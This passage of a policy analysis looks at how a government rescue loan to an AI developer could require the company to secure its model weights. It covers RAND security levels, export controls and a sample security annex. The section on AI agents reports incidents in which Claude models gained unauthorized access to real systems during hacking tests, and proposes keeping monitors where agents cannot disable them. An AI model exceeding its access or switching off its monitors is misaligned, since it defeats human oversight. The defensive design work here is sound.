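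A general law on model security would protect weights at healthy companies too. That might be the better policy, but more companies would have reason to lobby against it. A condition on rescue money would affect only companies that asked the government for help.

### Federal contracts, clearances and export orders

Government agencies can also require an AI supplier to protect its weights as a condition of a contract, but this works only if the supplier badly wants the business.

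Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that a leading developer can manage without federal contracts. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that President Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology after a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on military use. Government lawyers called the company an "unacceptable risk to national security" in March. Semafor nevertheless reported a $65 billion investment round for Anthropic by June. A company close to insolvency might value its federal contracts more, but canceling them could push it into bankruptcy.

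The dispute also shows the danger of using a security power to win another argument. In MLex's *Former national security officials say Anthropic risk designation 'pretextual'* (2026), former officials argue that the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful because the stated reason was a pretext. They were supporting one side in a lawsuit, but a rescue lender would still be wise to record a real security reason for each term it demanded.

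Security clearances bring more detailed obligations. A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and must appoint a security officer and control access to the secrets it holds. If the company has significant foreign ownership, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, must also review it. This review is separate from the CFIUS process and has its own deadlines, although one mitigation plan can sometimes satisfy both (Kyle 2022, *When CFIUS Mitigation Agreements and FOCI Reviews Overlap*). Verstein studied how this Defense Department program affects company boards.

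A letter about SpaceX shows how the program might reach an AI developer. In February 2026, the week SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI, senators raised questions about reports of Chinese investment in SpaceX. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) said the investments could jeopardize more than $3 billion in defense contracts, though it was unclear whether the stakes were large enough to influence the company. According to The American Bazaar, the senators asked whether SpaceX needed to mitigate foreign ownership under the clearance rules and whether CFIUS should review the investments.

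The clearance rules, however, protect classified information, and a commercial model's weights are not normally classified. Under the executive order on classification, information can be classified only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A minority government stake in the developer probably would not be enough. A version the company trained for the military could qualify, but the almost identical commercial version would still fall outside the rules.

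Export powers reach further into an AI company's ordinary business. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the company took both offline as a result. The restriction seems to have been brief, judging by the title of Hof's July 3 article (2026), *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail*.

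The order showed that the government could act quickly against an American developer without a foreign purchase. An export licence can also carry conditions, which makes it the nearest substitute for the communications licence behind a Team Telecom agreement. But a company needs an export licence only when export rules cover what it wants to share, so a developer that kept poorly secured weights in the United States might never have to apply for one.

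### If the company still goes bankrupt

If the rescue failed and the company went bankrupt, its security promise would weaken just when it had the most reason to sell its weights. In a Chapter 11 case, managers usually keep running the business under court supervision. With the judge's permission, they can reject a contract under which both sides still have duties, so the company could stop paying for the monitor and the extra guards. Rejection counts as a breach, and the government could claim damages, but it would normally share what was left with the other unsecured creditors.

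The court can also let a buyer take the company's assets free of most earlier claims, so a buyer of the weights might have no duty to follow the old security agreement. CFIUS could review a foreign purchase of the business, and export controls would still apply, but neither would cover an American buyer with careless security.

Bankruptcy also automatically freezes most attempts to enforce debts and contracts against the company, but there is an exception for government agencies enforcing public safety laws. An agency with a statute on model security would have a good chance of using the exception, whereas a court might see the Treasury as another lender enforcing a loan. Even a regulator has to keep its role separate from that of a creditor. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that the FCC could not cancel a bankrupt company's licences for failing to pay for them.

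The government could improve its position by taking a lien on the weights, a claim to them if the company does not repay. It could then object to a sale that did not protect its interest. At an auction, it could usually bid the unpaid loan in place of cash and take the weights itself. The lien would have to cover every copy and later version, and the government would need somewhere safe to keep the weights.

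The government could also lend to the company during its bankruptcy and make model-weight security a condition of the loan. The Treasury financed General Motors through bankruptcy in 2009 and backed the new company that bought its main assets. A court order approving a similar deal for an AI company could require the buyer to accept the security agreement, so the weights would never pass to an owner who wasn't bound by it.

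## What would an agreement have to say to keep model weights secure?

A court order or loan contract binds a company only to the terms it contains. If an AI company made a promise as vague as Consolidated's "all practicable measures" and then lost its weights, it would argue with the government about what had been practicable. A useful agreement would name the kinds of attackers the company must be able to stop, then break that goal into clauses an auditor can check.

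### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how capable an attacker must be to use each one. Each level on the scale describes the attackers that a company's defenses can probably stop, and includes the measures from the levels below it.

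| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Restricted software for reaching the weights, approval by several people |
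| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outbound data, protected computing |
| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defense |

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others doubted that any defense could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. A government lender would care most about the upper levels, where the experts disagreed most.

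RAND also warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A contract that only required the company to reach SL4 would leave room for dispute over what SL4 means, so it should state the level as a goal and then list the measures. It should also bar the company from using an average score to show compliance, because, as RAND points out, strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, even excellent encryption does not protect the weights if an engineer has left an unencrypted copy on a test server.

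### Work on stricter standards

A nonprofit group called the SL5 Task Force has begun to define requirements for SL5, the highest level on the scale. In March 2026 it released a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

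Under the draft, a developer keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code the developer has tested and digitally signed.

This design suits a company that uses a model for its own research, but not one that sells answers over the internet, because the public cannot reach any part of the network. RAND also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But a rescued company needs paying customers to repay its loan, so the lender would probably have to accept a lower security level for the models that earn money and reserve SL5 for unreleased ones.

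Anthropic wrote in the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, which would spread the work beyond the companies.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on broader guidance. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes a draft for organizations that build or use AI, with separate sets of controls planned for different uses. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that in May the institute was aiming to publish guidance that summer, and that an official conceded standards cannot keep pace with AI. Such general guidance would help a lender with ordinary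 matters such as passwords and suppliers, but it would not cover how a leading developer could keep a foreign intelligence service away from its weights.

### What the leading developers have promised

Anthropic calls its current set of protections ASL-3, a company standard separate from RAND's SL3. According to its policy page (Anthropic 2026), the controls it planned in October 2024 included approval by several people before anyone could reach the weights, temporary rather than permanent access, and fake weights to catch intruders. In May 2025 the company narrowed the standard to exclude threats from "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state.

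Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and moved its detailed goals into the roadmap. By January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI systems search them for suspicious behavior. By July 2027 it wants to have made "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Anthropic says in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", and that the goals may change. The public version also leaves out some details that would help an attacker. A lender would need to see those details, and the goals would have to become fixed duties that don't depend on the company's consent.

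The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger security once a model reaches a "High" capability rating, and mentions regular outside audits. As of 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's scale and recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

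All three companies wrote their own commitments and can rewrite them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. It says that being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

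*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts the leading developers at broadly SL3. This is an outsider's estimate, not an audit result, and it may be too high, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders and Anthropic's standard expressly excludes some of them. The same commentary describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the case suggests a lender should test a claim of SL3 before relying on it.

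### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. A company that breaks the law can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The law's reporting duty is also narrow. A company generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign agency could copy a model without triggering that part of the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but sets the usual reporting period at 72 hours.

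In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it buys, as Crowell & Moring note. A developer that does not sell to the Pentagon could avoid it. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) explains that the June 2026 executive order on reviewing new models applies according to their hacking ability, which officials measure with a classified test. The order does not focus on how well a model's owner guards it.

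In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require outside evaluators to be licensed. Neither provision would give a lender a standard for protecting weights.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlines a stronger law. High-risk developers would submit security plans and quarterly risk reports, and the government would inspect the developers and try to break into their systems. The researchers expect this approach to provide the most security of the four they compare, and to impose the greatest burden. A rescue agreement could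 require the same plans, reports, inspections and break-in tests.

### Counting the copies and the people

The first clause should require an inventory of every copy of the weights, with its location, its version and the person responsible for it. Copies accumulate easily because developers save unfinished versions during training, make compressed versions to cut costs and keep backups. *Security*, a 2025 talk on data centers and model weights, mentioned that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, although the practice was declining. The draft NIST guidance also recommends an inventory, and Farmer and Abutouq note that it should cover AI agents, access keys and data as well as models.

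An auditor should verify the company's list by scanning the storage systems for large files and comparing the results with the list and the cloud bills. They should also trace a random sample of copies and check that copies marked as deleted are gone. Stray copies of a frontier model are harder to overlook than stray documents because the weights can take up a terabyte.

The second clause should restrict access to the weights to a list of named people. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company drastically cuts the number of authorized people, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Much of this disagreement goes away if researchers can run and study the model through software that does not let them copy the weights. The list then needs to cover only people who can copy the weights or change the systems that protect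 them, including administrators who never work on the model but could give themselves permission to copy them.

The list should also include outsiders. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. An auditor would compare the list with the permissions set in the company's systems, check that people who recently left no longer have access, and try to open a protected file from an unlisted account.

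### Slowing down a thief

A limit on outbound data uses the size of the weights against the thief. The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, which gives these times:

| Limit on outbound data | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
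| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who takes over the software cannot raise it. But their method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs the company needs to send, which may not be true for a popular service. Models produce text in tokens, pieces of words that average about four characters. A service that sends out a million tokens a second would need about 32 megabits per second for the text alone, enough to carry a terabyte in under three days. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and severely hamper legitimate use.

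The limit on outgoing data should cover all sites together, since a thief who can reach ten copies could take a tenth of the file from each. It should also be based on the size of the smallest useful copy, because storing each weight with fewer bits can shrink a model by half. The auditor would inspect the device that enforces the limit, time a dummy file sent through it, and compare the total data that left with the company's records of answers sent to customers.

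The next clause concerns confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so even an administrator who controls the server cannot read them. The chip can also prove cryptographically what software it is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the technique, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for regular use with large models. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and chipmakers' guarantees do not cover an attacker who physically handles the chip.

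A company that needs a rescue cannot replace all its chips, and new security features take years to design. The agreement should therefore require the company to turn on whatever protection its current chips offer and to meet a higher standard when it next buys chips. The auditor would examine the cryptographic proofs, then test a sample of machines to see whether an administrator can read protected memory or load unsigned software.

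### Approval, vetting and reports

At least two people should have to approve any action that copies or moves the weights, releases their encryption keys or loosens a limit. The company can split the key so that neither approver can unlock the weights alone, because a written policy is not enough if one person can ignore it. The auditor would match each transfer in the logs with two approvals and ask one employee to attempt a transfer alone. The auditor should also look for approvals that arrive within seconds, a sign that the second person is approving without reading.

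Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff vetting, with interviews of the employee and their references at the top two. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks can be good enough against a foreign intelligence service, because a company cannot search government files. In a rescue, the government is already a party to the agreement and could help with the vetting. Layoffs and worthless shares may also make employees of a failing company more open to bribes, so the company should begin the first round of checks without delay. An auditor can confirm the dates and completeness of the files without reading every employee's private history.

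Incident reports need much shorter deadlines than Consolidated's 48 hours, and contractors should report directly to the monitoring agencies as well as to the company. The deadline should run from when somebody has reason to suspect a theft, since proof may take weeks. Fake weights are a good way to test this clause. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so the auditor can open them without warning and time the company's response. The auditor would also compare the security team's internal alerts with the incidents it reported.

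Finally, the company should pay outside specialists to try to steal the weights. For SL3, RAND recommends that an elite team do this with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code, and that it also test what a dishonest employee could do. The team can try to steal a dummy file as large as the real one. It should send its full report to the company and the agencies at the same time, so that managers cannot soften it, and return later to confirm that the flaws were fixed.

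### Foreign staff

A lender's requirement that only US citizens have access to the weights could break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents when they hire or fire. The Civil Rights Act separately forbids discrimination by national origin, and it protects naturalized citizens born in China as well as foreign employees.

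The first rule has an exception when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the employer to discriminate by citizenship. A clear requirement in the rescue agreement might qualify, but a court could ask whether a loan counts as a government contract. A statute would be safer. A company that adopted a citizens-only rule on its own, as a precaution, would be in a weaker position. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly turning away refugees and asylees on the mistaken ground that export law required it. The department dropped the case in 2025.

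A broad ban could also disrupt the business, as the Commerce Department's June order against foreign users of two Anthropic models did. Requiring a notice for each foreign employee, the kind of rule that Marlink broke, would be milder but still burdensome.

It would be better to vet everyone on the short access list the same way, whatever their citizenship, and to consider each person's foreign ties individually. The agreement could then require citizenship only for the few jobs that involve classified information. A foreign government might still threaten an employee's relatives, but two-person approval and limits on outbound data address that risk without assuming that citizens are always loyal.

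### AI agents with access

Older agreements regulate employees, contractors and visitors. At an AI developer, software agents may have more access than many of these people. Anthropic's researchers use an unreleased model to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). An agent that works through an engineer's account has the same access as the engineer, but citizenship and criminal record checks don't apply to it, and a fine would not deter it.

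Events in 2026 show why the agreement should expressly cover agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were in hacking tests with their safeguards turned off, and an outside firm's test environment had wrongly let them reach the internet. These test conditions were unusual, and none of the incidents amounted to a model stealing weights. Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In August it raised its rating of the risk that its models might tamper with an organization's systems from "very low" to "low".

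Thiergart and colleagues treat a disobedient or hijacked model as a kind of insider. Many of the defenses are the same, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it. A rescue agreement could start with four rules:

- "User" means any person or software agent, so every access clause covers both.
- Each agent has its own account and a named human supervisor, and cannot borrow an engineer's account.
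- No agent may copy weights, change security settings or alter the logs.
- An agent's approval never counts toward the two that a transfer needs.

The auditor would compare the register of agents with the accounts in use, then tell an agent to try to copy the dummy weights. The last rule could fail because a tired employee may approve whatever an agent recommends, so approvers should see the underlying request as well as the agent's summary.

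AI agents can also help with enforcement. Anthropic wants AI to search its development records for concerning behavior by people and models, and no human team could read so many logs. The company should run the monitoring AI separately from the agents it watches, so that they cannot switch it off.

### Who could inspect

An inspector would need to understand large computing clusters, the software that runs models, and the methods of foreign intelligence services. People with that mix of skills mostly work for AI developers, cloud companies or intelligence agencies. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, thank contributors who include current security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and former officials of Google and the National Security Agency. Such people may know a developer's systems well because they helped build them, or may hope to work for that developer next.

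The obvious public body to inspect a company's security is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 model assessments by May. But those assessments cover the abilities and dangers of models, not the security of the companies that hold them. The center also lacked permanent legal standing. Its director, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the post after four days because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic, even though he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. If experience at a developer disqualifies people, the government will struggle to find enough inspectors.

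A rescue would involve only one company, or a few, so the monitoring agencies could form a small joint team, borrow specialists from the Defense Department and hire an outside firm for the routine checks. They could bar team members from working for the company or its rivals for a year or two after they leave, but would have to pay well to compensate for that restriction. If the company supplied its logs in a standard electronic format, the inspectors could spend their time on suspicious entries and surprise tests.

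### A standard that rises with the attackers

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the newest AI models could break into a simulated company network that earlier models had failed to breach. If criminals get similar tools, defenses that met SL3 when the company signed might no longer stop the attackers that SL3 describes. The lender could not then rely on a fixed list of measures to keep the weights secure.

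An open-ended duty to be secure would be vague, alarm private investors, and conflict with the administration's policy against open-ended agreements. As a compromise, the agreement could list specific security measures and set a procedure for changing them. The agencies could review the measures every six months and propose changes, which would take effect unless the company showed that it could protect the weights equally well in another way. They could also demand that the company repair an urgent flaw within days. The agreement could require the outside testers to use the best AI hacking tools available to them, so the test would get harder each year without any change to the agreement's wording.

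The company needs some protection in return. It can change software quickly but needs longer to construct buildings or replace chips, and an impossible demand would put it in breach through no fault of its own. The agreement could allow more time for physical changes and provide public money for any that cost more than an agreed sum.

### A sample security annex

Suppose that an invented company, Larkfield AI, has 800 employees and receives a $2 billion federal loan in four equal instalments. Its main model has two trillion weights and takes up two terabytes, and the smallest useful copy takes up one. Larkfield sells only text. On average it sends customers 300,000 tokens a second, or about 10 megabits per second. Its security annex could fit on a page:

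1. **Goal.** Larkfield reaches SL3 within 6 months and SL4 within 24. An outside auditor must certify that it is on schedule before the Treasury pays each instalment.
2. **Copies.** Larkfield keeps no more than 14 copies of the weights, all in three approved data centers. It updates the inventory within an hour of any change.
3. **Access.** No more than 25 named people may copy the weights or change their protections. Each grant of access expires after eight hours.
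4. **Outbound data.** Within 90 days, hardware limits the combined flow from all systems holding weights to 20 megabits per second. An alarm alerts Larkfield and the agencies if the flow over any six hours exceeds recorded customer answers by 5 percent.
5. **Chips.** Larkfield switches on all available memory protection within 90 days. Every chip that handles weights has such protection within 24 months.
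6. **Approval.** Two people on the access list approve every copy, transfer, key release or change to a limit. The agencies receive an automatic notice of each one.
7. **Vetting.** Larkfield vets everyone on the access list before granting access and every 13 months afterwards.
8. **AI agents.** Every agent has its own account and a human supervisor. No agent may copy weights, give approval or alter logs.
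9. **Incidents.** Larkfield and its contractors telephone the agencies within one hour of suspecting a theft, report in writing within 24 hours and give a full account within five days.
10. **Tests.** Outside specialists attack the system for six weeks twice a year. Larkfield runs an automated attempt to remove a dummy file every week.
11. **Freeze.** The agencies or the third-party monitor may halt all transfers of weights for 72 hours on suspicion alone.
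12. **Changes.** The agencies review these terms every six months and may require an urgent repair within 72 hours.

The fourth clause shows why the numbers have to be chosen together. Customer answers use about half of the 20 megabits, so a thief could take at most about 28 gigabytes in the six hours before the alarm sounded, less than 3 percent of the smallest useful copy. A thief who stayed below the 5 percent threshold would need more than six months to take that copy. The limit would also inconvenience Larkfield when it moved the full model to a new data center. Sending it would take over nine days even if customers received nothing, so the company would have to carry it there on encrypted drives.

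The annex would be weakest against people with legitimate authority. Two of the 25 could conspire to raise the limit or walk out with a drive. The agencies would receive an automatic notice if the limit were raised, but this would only help if someone were monitoring the notices, including at night. Guards and searches would be needed to stop people from taking a drive.

Through distillation, a rival can extract a model's abilities without taking its weights. It trains its own model on the better model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, they would total about 64 gigabytes, but Larkfield's alarm would not go off because all of it would be recorded as ordinary customer traffic.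 Preventing this requires checking customers' identities and watching for accounts that behave alike.

Employees also know how the company builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge cannot be isolated as a single digital file and may pass to a rival in a short conversation. It proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting such knowledge. Larkfield's agreement could require confidentiality terms and keep research teams apart, but an auditor would have no equivalent of the dummy file for testing whether secrets had leaked through employees.

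## How could an agreement limit sales of weights or compute to foreign buyers?

The agreement would need its own sales terms because Larkfield's annex and export law both leave gaps. The annex requires every copy of the company's weights to stay in three approved data centers, so sending a copy abroad would violate it. But it gives the agencies no basis for deciding on a request to add a fourth data center in Abu Dhabi, and it doesn't limit renting out idle chips. As of December 2026, the United States has no export classification specifically for model weights, and its new rule on rented compute mainly concerns data centers in other countries.

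### What a foreign buyer could get

An AI company has six main things to sell to a foreign customer. They differ most in whether the seller can take them back.

| What the company sells | What the buyer could do | Can the seller withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Run, alter, retrain or pass on the model | No. A court order cannot find hidden copies |
| A licence to host the weights abroad | Run the model for its own customers | Only if the seller controls the machines or the decryption keys |
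| Access through an interface | Ask questions and collect the answers | Yes, at once |
| Rented compute | Train or run any model | Yes, but the buyer keeps whatever it has trained |
| Chips | Train or run any model for as long as the chips last | No |
| A whole data center | Do the same on a larger scale, and rent capacity to others | Rarely, unless the seller stays on as operator |

American developers normally sell only access through an interface. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) contrasts this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A buyer with its own copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which takes far less compute than the original training. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.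 Even if a developer sells the weights privately to a single buyer, it may not know a year later how many copies exist.

Hosting licences vary the most. In a careful arrangement, the weights stay encrypted and each machine must fetch a key from the seller's American server whenever it starts. The seller can end the licence by refusing to send the key. If the buyer holds the keys, the licence is effectively a sale. Even the careful arrangement works only if the buyer cannot read a chip's memory while the model is running, and a buyer that owns the building has physical access to the chips and plenty of time to try.

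### Export rules on weights

A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the first American export control aimed at model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open model.

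It also meant that a cloud provider could be liable for helping a foreign customer export a controlled model without a licence, so Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) advised providers to ask whether customers planned to export the models they trained.

Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply with the rule. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule, and the government never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government did not formally repeal the rule until November 19, 2026, when it also deleted the classification for model weights.

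Under general export rules, a company still needs a licence to knowingly supply an embargoed country, a buyer on the Commerce Department's blacklist or a foreign weapons program. But it generally won't need one to sell a commercial model to an ordinary company in a friendly country.

The government can still impose a licence requirement on a particular model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering foreign nationals everywhere, including the company's own employees. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the most likely authority is a 2018 law that lets Commerce privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce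 had often sent such letters about chips, but never one this broad.

Two weeks later, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if the company fell short or circumstances changed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

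A similar letter could stop a rescued company's planned sale of weights within hours, faster than most lawsuits. But Commerce would need a legal ground that covered the sale, and the June order also cut off American customers because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. A contract could restrict only the dangerous sale, without affecting ordinary customers.

### Export rules on chips and rented compute

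Advanced chips are under much tighter control. A seller needs a licence to send them to China and many other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Since November 2023, a seller has also needed a licence to supply them to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company receives them (Greenberg Traurig, 2026).

The most advanced chips still cannot be sold to China, but since January 2026 the Commerce Department has reviewed sales of some less advanced ones case by case. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) lists a 25 percent tariff, a 50 percent cap on volume, testing by an outside laboratory and strict checks on customers among the conditions. The text published by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, also requires applicants to list remote users in China and seven other places.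 A rescue agreement could easily include the same requirement.

For years, foreign companies could get around these rules by renting chips. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent the same chip in Malaysia. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) adds that BIS took a similar view of software on an American server, provided foreign users could not download it.

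*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule of November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the site will supply a significant amount of compute to firms with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It uses the term "super intelligence" chips because a recent executive order replaced the words "artificial intelligence".

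The threshold is a combined 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. At typical efficiency, they would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A customer below the threshold would struggle to train a leading model from scratch, but could adapt an existing model or run one for its own users.

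Data centers that share work over a network count as one, Morrison Foerster notes, so an operator cannot escape the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Centers that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS sees a high risk that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will end up elsewhere, so shipments to those countries now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American-owned.

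The controls apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. They do not appear to cover a company that rents chips in Texas to a foreign customer, because the chips never leave the country. For a rescued AI company with idle American data centers, this may be the most important gap in the rules.

Congress has considered closing the gap. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler in 2025, would extend export controls to remote use. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Senate was still considering its own proposals in mid-November. The bill will lapse in early January unless the Senate passes it first. A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce, according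 to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

### What a rescue agreement would add

| Sale | Export rule in December 2026 | Gap for the agreement to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, sold or hosted abroad | No classification of their own, only general limits on buyers and uses | Most sales to friendly countries |
| Interface access | Normally no licence, though Commerce has imposed one by letter | Large or unidentified users |
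| Compute in the United States | Renting it out is generally not an export | Nearly all foreign customers |
| Compute abroad | Licence for chips that will give China-linked firms more than the threshold | Smaller amounts, and risky customers from other countries |
| Chips and data centers | Licence for many countries and for Chinese-owned firms everywhere | Sales to other countries, and later resale |

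A contract would also be more stable than the export rules. The rule on weights lasted 22 months on paper but the government never enforced it, and the June order lasted 18 days. A company that took a five-year loan could agree to five years of sales limits that would still apply if the next administration changed export policy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the National Security Council and the Treasury, a likely lender, with writing the November compute rule. The agreement should still keep the lender's consent separate from an export licence, because otherwise the company could present a licence for the chips as approval to put weights on them.

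### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft faced much the same question as a rescue lender when it agreed to invest in G42 in April 2024, because G42 wanted American chips and models but had long-standing links to Chinese companies.

AGBI described the result as a national security agreement between G42 and the United States. Microsoft called it a binding agreement that backed the partnership with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The distinction matters because a government may not be able to enforce a contract between two companies. Neither company has published the full text, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who joined G42's board, described several of its terms:

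- G42 would remove Chinese equipment from its systems.
- It would check who was using Microsoft's technology, and would not let Chinese firms use it to train models.
- Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and take disputes to arbitration in London, so nobody would have to rely on the Emirati courts.

The companies put off the hardest part, exporting advanced chips and model weights. Smith said this could happen in a second phase and would need American approval. For the weights, Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center with its own restrictions on who could enter.

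The Commerce Department approved the export of chips to a Microsoft-run site in the UAE later in 2024. The licence reportedly required Microsoft to keep out people working for Chinese organizations and anyone on the department's blacklist. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had brought in chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s under the Biden administration, and had since received licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. It was using the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

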